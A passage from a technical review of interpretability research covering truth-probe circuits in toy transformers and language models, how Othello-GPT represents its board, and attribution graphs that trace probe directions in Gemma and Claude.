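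The most obvious explanation is the saving in loss, which is about 0.011 bits at ρ = 0.999 and exactly zero at ρ = 1, so training favors continued attention to the first pair only at ρ = 0.999. With fixed attention, cancellation forms because it removes clutter, and the truth co-occurrence hypothesis isn't needed to explain it, but with trainable attention, false texts seem to be essential. To test whether co-occurrence itself matters, one could keep the same share of wrong attributes but make the two attributes in each text right or wrong independently. In the experiments so far, they are either both right or both wrong.

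### Variations between runs

Some fully trained networks also lack the tidy value matrix described above. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze random embeddings and trained the rest of the network, the matrix had nearly the same pattern. When they trained the embeddings too, part of the cancellation happened in the embeddings instead. A subject's vector was roughly the negative of its attribute's vector along the direction in which the embeddings varied most. The pattern in the matrix was then weaker and differed more from run to run.

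Deeper networks can compare the first pair in more than one way. In four out of five runs with three layers, the network made the comparison at the position of the first attribute, and attention in the next layer copied the result to the second subject. In other runs, the second subject's position attended directly to both tokens of the first pair, as in the one-layer model. A probe at the second subject would succeed in both cases.

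How well truth can be read depends on token position and network size. Ravfogel and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a random true text scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. They varied the number of memorised facts from 512 to 4,096. At the second subject, one-layer networks with 64 to 256 dimensions reached between 0.75 and 0.96, but those with 32 dimensions stayed near 0.5. At the first attribute, no network exceeded 0.62, although the toy theory predicts that truth should be readable there too. The token after the first attribute is a random subject, so a network with trainable attention gains nothing by computing truth before the second subject.

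### Testing the mechanism

The explanation of the simplified network meets most of the criteria set out earlier. It traces the probe's score back to individual entries of the value matrix and identifies normalisation as the step that makes truth linearly readable.

It also predicts the effect of damaging the circuit. Suppose all coefficients are 1. If we stop "Paris" from contributing in(France), the squared length of the sum is 1 for true pairs and 3 for false ones, so the gap halves but truth stays readable. If we delete the attribute's whole contribution, both squared lengths are 2 and the probe fails.

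The mechanism should fail on unfamiliar words in a way that isn't obvious from the probe alone. If neither the subject nor the attribute appeared in training, the value matrix stores nothing for either, so the sum is zero and the pair looks true. If only the subject is unfamiliar, nothing cancels the attribute's two terms, so the pair looks false.

We can also rebuild the representation from the equations for W. Ravfogel and colleagues show with heat maps that the trained matrix has the predicted blocks. Measuring how much variance the equations leave unexplained would make this comparison precise, especially for the networks with trained embeddings, where the resemblance is weaker.

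The origin is less settled than the mechanism, because of the disagreement at ρ = 1 and because no theory yet predicts how the delay depends on ρ. The kind of falsehood in the data may also matter. In the artificial texts, wrong attributes are random, so only the correct ones can be memorised. If half the texts about France consistently named Lyon as its capital, nothing in the data would mark Paris as the true answer.

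In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors followed a coherent rule, the models did not filter them out. They gave the correct solution 43.5 to 48.8% of the probability, whereas matching the frequencies in the training data would have given it 50%. The circuit that Ravfogel and colleagues describe also separates regular patterns from irregular ones, so it would classify a misconception as true if people repeated it consistently enough.

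### Natural sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. They made false versions by replacing the attribute with another of the same kind, then paired sentences so that both were true or both were false. The models had up to nine layers, each with two attention heads and an MLP. These models also memorised the facts first. Truth became linearly readable later, almost perfectly in the last layer, and their predictions became less certain after false sentences.

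This shows that the pattern of training doesn't depend on four-token texts or on the absence of MLPs. But the researchers built the data so that true statements occurred together, so the experiment can't show that ordinary text would have the same effect. Each model also learned only one relation, so we don't know whether the same direction would work for both languages and capitals. The matching sequence of phases doesn't identify the circuit, because an MLP could also compare a subject with its attribute.

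They then had Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, complete sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe on the middle and late layers distinguished true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy. To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the average vector of false sentences from that of true ones, multiplied the difference by 3 and added it at every position in layer 11. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

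The first result shows that Llama is sensitive to false context. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts this, but imitation would also explain it. If a prompt pairs two people with the wrong languages, a model could continue that pattern without representing truth.

The steering result shows that later layers respond to a direction computed from this one relation, but that direction need not represent truth in general. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports both general and domain-specific truth directions in a larger Llama model. Steering along the domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly worsened its performance.

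Neither test checks whether terms cancel or whether the vector's length changes. Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim to have found their circuit in Llama. They think real language models are unlikely to use the same mechanism, and describe theirs as "one, and probably not a unique, mechanism".

### Signs of a different mechanism in larger models

Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B give more reason for doubt. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the model groups of four statements in which the first three were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how well a probe could classify the context as true or false, and how much more uncertain the model was after false context.

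| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty (entropy) after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77.2 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Memorisation and readability rise together here, without the long delay and sudden jump of the small models. The probe improves most between steps 1,000 and 20,000, while the model is still learning many of the facts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similarly gradual change in OLMo-3. In the 7-billion-parameter version, a truth probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.105 at the end of the second.

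A gradual curve doesn't rule out the small models' two phases. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, a large model keeps encountering new facts, so it could go through both phases at a different time for each fact. The average over many sudden jumps would look smooth. Tracking individual facts, grouped by when the model memorised them, could show whether the change for each fact is sudden or gradual.

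The result for normalisation is harder to reconcile with the toy model. In Pythia, truth becomes readable gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation makes truth separable. The toy model has no other non-linear step that could do this, but a large transformer also has MLPs and the softmax in each attention head.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured how much attention and the MLP contribute to the truth direction in 14 small language models. It read the activation vector at the full stop so that the answer word was not at the probed position. At the layer where truth was most readable, attention contributed more than the MLP did, and one block later the MLP worked against the truth direction. This is compatible with a circuit in which attention brings subject and attribute together, but it doesn't favour cancellation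 over other ways of comparing them, because any information about earlier words has to reach the full stop through attention.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were almost perfect on these sentences from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they got negated sentences systematically backwards, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A circuit that only checks whether two names belong together would make this mistake, since it ignores the word "not". The early layers may therefore contain a matching mechanism, though not necessarily the one in the toy model.

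By the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated sentences. For this, the model has to combine the match with the negation using another exclusive-or, which no part of the toy model could compute. A sentence is true if either the names match or it contains "not", but not both.

A model also can't rely on memorised partners to judge a statement like "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", because it can't have stored the answer to every such sum. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable much later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that probes generalised less well as the number of steps grew. The model must first calculate the left-hand side. It could then compare its answer with the stated one by cancellation, as the toy model does with capitals, but we can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether it does.

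## How does Othello-GPT compute the board state that probes read?

Truth is hard to trace in a language model partly because nobody can write down exactly what the model should compute. The board game Othello avoids this problem because a short program can compute the board position from the list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. It has eight layers, 512-dimensional activation vectors and about 25 million parameters.

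In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares far away.

Li and colleagues trained the model to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, written as sequences of square names, without giving it the rules or the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data all games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

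### Black and white, mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activation vectors until a non-linear probe classified one disc as a different colour, and the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This suggested that the model stored the board non-linearly and used it to predict moves.

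In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a neuron in layer 5 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7) that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was about to move, and to the opposite colours when white was. A simpler description covers both cases: D1 holds the opponent's disc ("theirs") and E2 holds a disc of the player about to move ("mine").

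Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes for mine, yours and empty. These were over 99% accurate, whereas linear probes for black and white reached at most 75%. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is using an exclusive-or, which no linear probe can do. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probes computed this exclusive-or themselves. In support of this, a linear colour probe trained only on positions with black to move was almost perfect, and it worked reasonably well with white to move once its answers were reversed.

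The new directions can also steer the model. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the direction for the other label at every layer. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the model's top predictions then had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change to the activations.

A researcher who had probed only for black and white would have reported that the board is not linearly decodable. Nanda and colleagues compare this to a network that calculates gravity and stores the square of a distance. Its representation would be linear for squared distance but non-linear for distance. The unit being probed can matter as well as the labels. According to *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), the linear features of a transformer trained on Sudoku correspond to the groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than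 to single cells.

With relative labels, the network can use one set of weights to find legal moves for both players, because swapping the colours of all the discs turns black's legal moves into white's.

### How much of the board needs explaining

Some of the board is easy to predict without simulating the game. In October 2026, Garg tested Othello-GPT with the floor-and-ceiling method described earlier. Always guessing the most common label is right for 46% of squares. Predicting from only the square's position and the move number raises accuracy to 62%. Adding who placed a disc on each square, and how long ago, raises it to about 80%. That information is enough to reconstruct the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped.

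| Labels | Placement without flips (%) | Linear probe (%) | Non-linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80 | 74 | 89 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 81 | 99 | 98 |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than placement alone, so its score isn't evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for mine and theirs recovers 92% of what placement leaves unexplained. The maximum possible is 100%, because the moves determine the board. Garg's non-linear probe for black and white scored lower than Li and colleagues', probably because Garg used far fewer training positions.

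The placement predictor is least accurate on occupied squares, where it is right only about 65% of the time. An explanation of the probe's success therefore has to cover both how the model records which squares players have used and how it does the much harder task of working out who owns each disc now.

### Empty squares

A disc never leaves the board in Othello, so a square is empty if nobody has played on it (apart from the four central squares, which are never empty). The first attention layer can compute which squares are empty by collecting the earlier moves.

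Nanda and colleagues checked this in the weights. They passed each move's embedding through the matrices that a first-layer head uses to copy information, then compared the result with the probe's direction for "this square is empty". For the best-matching head, the cosine similarity averaged −0.86 over the 60 squares, so the vector it copies for a played move points nearly opposite to "empty". A probe for empty squares was right 76.8% of the time before the first attention layer and 98.9% immediately after it.

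*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a set of research notes, follows the computation in individual games. For each of the 60 squares, the first MLP has one neuron that responds only when a player has just moved there. Attention heads bring in the earlier moves. One head copies mainly from one move back and another from two moves back, while others attend to every second move before that. The author traced only the two most recent moves in full.

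Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves so far, so it is one of the concepts that need no non-linear step. We can trace the probe's score through the network's weights almost back to the input.

### A rule for three squares

Ownership is harder. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* starts with square C4 after the sixth move of one game. The probe failed to identify the disc's owner after layer 0 but correctly classified the disc as "theirs" after layer 1.

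Most of the change came from the MLP in layer 1, and the largest contribution came from neuron 421, or L1N421. When active, this neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Its rule is:

if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

Letters name rows here, so B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below A4. A disc played on A4 often traps discs below it, which then belong to the player who has just moved. To the player about to move, those discs are "theirs".

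Two neurons in layer 0 help implement the rule. L0N260 responds to a move on A4 and activates L1N421. L0N377 suppresses L1N421 if nobody has played on B4. Three attention heads carry the information about B4 and keep L0N377 inactive if someone played there earlier. The author did not trace how the network checks C4.

The rule is sometimes wrong, because a move on A4 may trap discs along the row or a diagonal and leave the column unchanged. In 13 of the 50 games examined, B4 or C4 was not "theirs" after the move on A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty and L1N421 stayed inactive, as the rule requires. In the other seven, at least one of the two discs was "mine", and the neuron pushed it the wrong way. The probe eventually read the right owner in all seven, after layer 1 in one game, layer 3 in four and layer 4 in two. Other parts of the network must have outweighed the mistake,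 but the notes do not identify them.

L1N421 contributed about 37% of the change for C4 in the original game, and the move on A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation. The traced path therefore explains about 22% (0.37 × 0.60) of one change on one square. The author conjectures that the network computes the whole board by adding up very many rules like this one.

### Why the network can't replay the game

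An ordinary program would keep one board and update it after each move. Some of Othello-GPT's features seem suited to this. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can also identify the discs that the latest move flipped. Applying those flips to the previous board would give the new one. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc, the model predicted moves largely as if that disc had kept its old owner, with an average of 0.49 errors instead of 1.69.

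But a transformer can't repeat this update for a whole game. Suppose the board after move 20 is complete at the end of layer 4. The vector for move 21 can get that board only through attention in layer 5 or later, so the board after move 21 could be complete at the end of layer 5 at the earliest. Each further move takes at least one more layer, and the network ends at layer 7, so the updates could reach move 23 at most. Nanda and colleagues point out that such a program would need 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game.

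The network can still reuse partly computed boards. At move 21, layer 3 can read whatever layer 2 and earlier layers have computed about moves 1 to 20. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found evidence that the network does this. Most attention heads attend either to moves by the player about to move or to moves by the opponent. This distinction is useful for copying ownership, because "mine" after one move is "yours" after the next, so a head must swap the labels only when it reads from an odd number of moves back.

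Maar proposed that these heads take a weighted average of each disc's past owners, giving more weight to recent moves and the most weight to moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the network had the wrong owner for D3 until attention copied the result of a flip three moves earlier. To test the idea, Maar kept little more than the ownership and "flipped" directions in the vectors that the heads read. The heads' output then indicated the same owner as their normal output 82% of the time on occupied squares. Maar calls the result a rough approximation of what attention does.

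### A failed test of local rules

If attention copies old owners, the MLPs must still compute the new flips. Maar expected to find neurons that each detect a particular flip. For instance, one neuron in layer 1 seemed to respond when a disc on H7, G6 or F5 trapped a diagonal line ending at C2. Maar listed all rules of this kind, each defined by an end square, a direction and a number of trapped discs, and used the neurons' average activity to match them to rules.

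The test kept only the neurons whose rules applied to the current move and held all the others at their average values. If the list was right, the discs should still have flipped. In most layers, however, this did no better than holding every neuron at its average. It did better only in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that few were left to hold at their averages.

Maar considers this mild evidence against the theory that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. The test covered only one family of rules, and Maar can't exclude a programming error. The matching was also crude, since a neuron could count as following a rule without writing the flip into the residual stream. Still, the failure shows that a few convincing examples prove little, since Maar had traced two flips to single neurons and the one that went through the full test passed it.

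### Neurons that read the board

The clearest evidence for rules comes from neurons that use the board to find legal moves. One of them, the neuron that led Nanda to the relative labels, responds when C0 is empty, D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine" (columns count from 0). These squares lie on a diagonal, so a disc on C0 would trap the one on D1.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such neurons by training a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation. Each prediction used the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it had flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

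They also tested whether the network relies on these neurons. For each square, they chose two lines of discs that would each make a move there legal, one diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one line, then compared positions in which only that line was present with control positions in which only the other was. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle 4 × 4 block:

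| Effect on the legal move | Targeted line | Control line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The neurons matter more for the line that their trees describe, as expected, though the difference was smaller when Singh and colleagues included the squares near the centre. But in about two thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise that the move is legal.

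The 913 neurons don't amount to an explanation of how the network computes the board. The trees receive the correct board as input, so a good tree for a neuron that detects legal moves describes what the network does with the board after computing it. L1N421 is different because it helps to compute the board. According to Singh and colleagues, the network mostly computes the board in layers 0 to 4 and mostly uses it in layers 5 and 6. They found fewer neurons that follow simple rules in the earlier layers.

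They also list mechanisms that their method would miss, citing Maar for global "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow local rules. This description fits the copying by attention heads, but not Maar's proposal for how the MLPs compute new flips, which consisted of local rules and was the one that failed.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes several layers gradually building the board while several layers already use it, which would explain why researchers often have to change the board at more than one layer to control the output. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most remaining empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler shortcut could be enough to predict them. But changing the board representation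 still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network appears to use both the shortcut and the board.

### What the directions have in common

A linear probe for the whole board has 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each combination of square and label. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these are 192 separate facts about the network. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. A linear map shared by all squares turns the activation vector into a matrix B, and the score for a square and label is

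score = r·(B f)

This probe uses 52 numbers per square and two per label. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, while the ordinary probes use 98,304. When the ordinary probes were compressed to the same size by a standard method, they reached only 85%, so reaching 99% at this size depends on treating squares and labels as separate factors.

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the probe never received. About 60% of each vector's nearest neighbours belong to adjacent squares. Row and column distances between squares explain 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. When the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, these distances explained 24%, so part of the pattern comes from the statistics of Othello positions and part from the network.

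Lee and colleagues found a shorter description of the format in which Othello-GPT represents the board, but this leaves open how the network computes the board state. They did not study how the structure relates to the network's mechanism, and they do not claim that Othello-GPT multiplies square vectors by label vectors.

### Does a long list of rules explain the linear result?

Irregular rules that are often wrong individually could still produce a board state that a probe reads correctly, as long as their sum is right. Every neuron can add to the direction for C4, and the probe reads the total. If L1N421 wrongly adds 1 towards "theirs" and three later neurons each add 0.8 towards "mine", the total is 1.4 towards "mine" and the probe is right. The format is regular because the neurons that detect legal moves apply fixed weights to the stream, so "D1 is theirs" must have the same effect on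 them whichever rule produced it.

The network's mistakes are consistent with this explanation. A program that updated the board exactly would be as reliable at the end of a game as at the start. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% near the end. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. However, copying errors in the attention heads could produce the same trend.

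The other answer is that the list explains too little, even if every rule on it is correct. Nobody in these studies has rebuilt the board from a collection of rules. The best-traced rule accounts for a fifth of one change, and the only broad test of flipping rules failed. Even a complete list would not explain why the directions for different squares share common factors.

The same format also appears under different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one transformer on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost trapped discs flip. The probe directions for the two games had cosines of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, and directions from one game could steer the model in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. Linear boards don't seem to require a deep model. According to Singh and colleagues, *Linear Latent World Models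 in Simple Transformers* (2023) found weaker linear boards even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which has no later layers to correct a rule like L1N421's.

The two answers are compatible, since a list of rules would explain the mechanism but not the origin of the shared format. The most useful evidence about the mechanism may be mistakes in the board state at intermediate layers. A tidy procedure and a long list of rules can produce the same final board, but only the list predicts that probes will briefly read my disc on B4 as "theirs" after a move on A4.

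## Can the computation behind a probe be traced in a large language model?

Researchers could follow single neurons in Othello-GPT, but many neurons in a large language model respond to several unrelated concepts. To trace a concept such as toxicity in a large model, researchers therefore first replace the MLPs with components that are easier to interpret.

### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder is a network that learns to imitate an MLP. It receives the same input vector x and approximates the MLP's output as a sum of fixed directions:

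MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each f is the strength of one feature, which the transcoder computes from x with a dot product and a threshold. Training penalises active features, so almost all the strengths are zero for any one token. A transcoder describes how the MLP gets from its input to its output, whereas a sparse autoencoder, which also produces a short sum, only rewrites a vector that already exists. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* applied transcoders to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

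*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can therefore represent the same concept being strengthened over several consecutive layers. The paper's largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%.

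### Building an attribution graph

To explain one output on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model and record its attention weights and normalization denominators. They hold these fixed, replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add a correction at each layer and position for the transcoder's error. The only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and corrections.

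Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature receives 1.2 from one earlier feature (strength 2, weight 0.6), 0.5 from another (strength 1, weight 0.5), 0.2 from a token's embedding and −0.1 from a correction. Its total input is 1.8. In the attribution graph, these four sources are nodes, and their contributions are the edges leading to the feature. The researchers follow the edges back from the score of the predicted token and delete the nodes with little influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour.

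With the corrections, the substitute's activations match the original model's exactly on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is exact because the corrections make up for everything the transcoder misses, so the match isn't evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. Without corrections or frozen attention, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on only 50% of the prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), transcoders for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched it 98.7% of the time.

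Replacements that imitate each MLP about equally well can also differ in how well they preserve the model's behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders distorted the model's predictions more than simplified versions of the original neurons did, even when the two had similar reconstruction errors.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features and comparing the predicted effects with those in the original model. One layer later, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

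The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. When an induction head completes a repeated phrase, for example, the graph shows which earlier token the head copied but omits the interesting part of the computation, how the head found that token.

### Aiming the graph at a probe

A graph that starts from the next token can miss a concept the model represents but does not express. Suppose a harassment report quotes an insult and continues "The platform", and the model predicts "removed" next. The graph for "removed" may not include the features that made the insult recognisable as toxic.

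Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, therefore started the graph from a probe's score instead of a token's score, a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. Both scores are dot products with an activation vector, so the rest of the procedure stays the same. The method extends the earlier split of a probe's score into contributions from each layer by tracing those contributions back to the tokens.

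They studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each concept, they computed a direction by subtracting the average vector of 5,000 negative examples from the average vector of 5,000 positive ones. They then chose the layer where the positive examples' average score rose most steeply, because they reasoned that the model was building the representation there and not just carrying it forward. In Gemma, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

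For each prompt, they made one graph for the probe and another for the next token. They then switched off the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. The table gives the probe's average score in Gemma and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the predicted token changed.

| Concept | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features | Without shared features |
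|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, switching off about 190 probe-only features removed 60% of the score without changing any predicted tokens. Switching off about 350 token-only features changed every prediction but left the score almost the same. So the graphs identify features that affect the probe, and many of these would be missing from an ordinary attribution graph.

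Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying recruit mechanistically distinct and causally separable circuits". That conclusion is too strong, because the features shared by both graphs matter just as much as those found only in the probe's graph. For toxicity, removing about 166 shared features lowered the score slightly more than removing the probe-only features did. For truthfulness, the shared features accounted for 93% of the score, while removing the probe-only features lowered it by only 29% and changed a quarter of the predictions.

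The separation also follows partly from how they chose the features. A probe-only feature is by definition one that the token's graph left out, usually because it had little estimated influence on the token. If removing such features had often changed the token, the graphs would have been wrong. This makes the experiment a good check on the graphs, but weaker evidence that the two computations are separate in the model. The experiment also had no condition that removed an equal number of random features, so it doesn't show how easily any large deletion changes a prediction or a score.

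The results in Llama are less clear. Removing probe-only features lowered the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10, again without changing the predicted token. The truthfulness score stayed at 0.11, but that probe was only 55% accurate and its graph had about 11 features of its own, so there was little to trace. The sentiment score went from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude, but the score changed sign and its magnitude grew about five times larger. Removing the source of a signal should not have this effect, so some of the deleted features must have been counteracting others, or the deletion disturbed later layers.

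### Predicting which probes work

Palit and colleagues also asked whether the shape of a graph predicts the probe's accuracy. They described each graph by 35 numbers, such as its density and how concentrated influence is in a few nodes, and averaged each number over 100 prompts for each concept and layer. A model that combines many small decision trees predicted the accuracy of held-out probes in Gemma with an R² of 0.84. A linear model reached 0.33, and predicting from the layer number alone did worse than guessing the average. Accurate probes tended to have graphs with stronger features and with influence concentrated in fewer of them.

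An R² of 0.84 probably overstates how well this would work for a new concept. There were only about 100 combinations of concept and layer, and the test held out individual combinations rather than whole concepts. The toxicity probe at layer 15 could therefore be in the test set while those at layers 14 and 16 were in the training set. From the middle of the network onwards, the graphs of neighbouring layers overlap by about 90%, so the statistical model could do well by interpolating between layers.

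Holding out a whole concept is a better test. In Gemma, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. In Llama, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 for the held-out concepts.

Palit and colleagues suggest that graph structure could indicate, without a probe, how well a model has encoded a concept. But every graph starts from a direction they computed from labelled examples, so the method needs the same labels as a probe.

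### What the direction stands for

The graph traces whatever direction the researchers choose. For the reasoning probe, the positive examples were questions that require combining several facts, and the negative examples were simple trivia questions from another dataset. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no trivia prompts. It responds to phrases that offer two alternatives, such as "formal or casual". The probe may therefore partly detect a style of question common in one dataset. If so, even a perfect graph would partly explain how the model detects that style rather than how it reasons.

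The direction Palit and colleagues traced also differs from the probe whose accuracy they measured. Their graphs start from the plain difference between the two averages, but the accuracies come from a version corrected for other variation in the activations. In the earlier example with cats and happiness, this would mean tracing (1, 0) instead of the working probe, (1, −1), so the graph would include the causes of happiness. They chose the plain difference because earlier work had found that it has more effect on a model's output. That is a good reason to use it for steering, but it is still a different direction from the probe they tested.

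They also report that the directions for the four concepts are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.069, and attribute this to the model's geometry. But they had first applied Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes directions perpendicular by subtracting from each one its overlap with the previous ones. For example, if the directions for cats and happiness are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, the procedure replaces the second with (0, 1). We can therefore learn almost nothing about the model from the reported cosines. The cosines before orthogonalisation would have been informative.

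### Features at the wrong depth

For toxicity, the graphs suggest a simple mechanism that could not be inferred from the probe's accuracy. Two features in the first layer carry most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to swear words and slurs, and each appears in about half of the prompts. When either is active, the predicted score rises by more than 17 points. The training examples paired offensive sentences with polite versions of the same content, so offensive words were the most obvious difference between the classes.

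Cross-layer transcoders, however, tend to place features too early. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows this with a hand-built network for the function (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the parts of the two exclusive-ors, and the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced all 16 outputs without using any second-layer features. It learned a lookup table in the first layer and wrote the final answer from there. The penalty on active features encourages such shortcuts, because letting an active feature write to more layers adds less to the penalty than activating another feature later.

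The post reports a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B. With a cross-layer transcoder, probably the one Palit and colleagues used, nearly all the influence on the predicted token came from features in the first two layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the influence was spread about evenly across layers. A model could plausibly recognise slurs in its first layer, since a token or two is often enough to identify them. But the graph can't rule out intermediate steps that the transcoder skipped. Repeating the analysis with a separate transcoder for each layer would help check for such steps.

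The truthfulness features are harder to interpret. Palit and colleagues call one of the most informative a falsehood detector because it responds to place names, and many of the false statements contained mismatched places. But a feature that only detects place names would respond to Paris and Berlin alike, so another part of the model must distinguish which is the capital of France. Their descriptions of some features also vary. They describe one as marking proper names and academic institutions in one passage, and French names and French text in another.

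The graph holds the attention weights fixed, so if attention performs the check, the graph can't show how. It would also miss the toy truth circuit entirely, because that network has no MLP and separates true from false by rescaling, which the graph holds fixed too.

The features that best predict a probe's score recur across graphs for different prompts, appearing 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. However, each graph describes one prompt in a finished model, and none shows why training produced these features. Comparing graphs from copies of a model saved during training could at least show when the features formed.

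### How Claude counts characters

Researchers have traced a simpler quantity much further. In many emails and old documents, every line has the same maximum width, and a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to know how long each token is, add up the lengths since the last line break, and compare the total with the width of earlier lines. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Claude predicts a line break.

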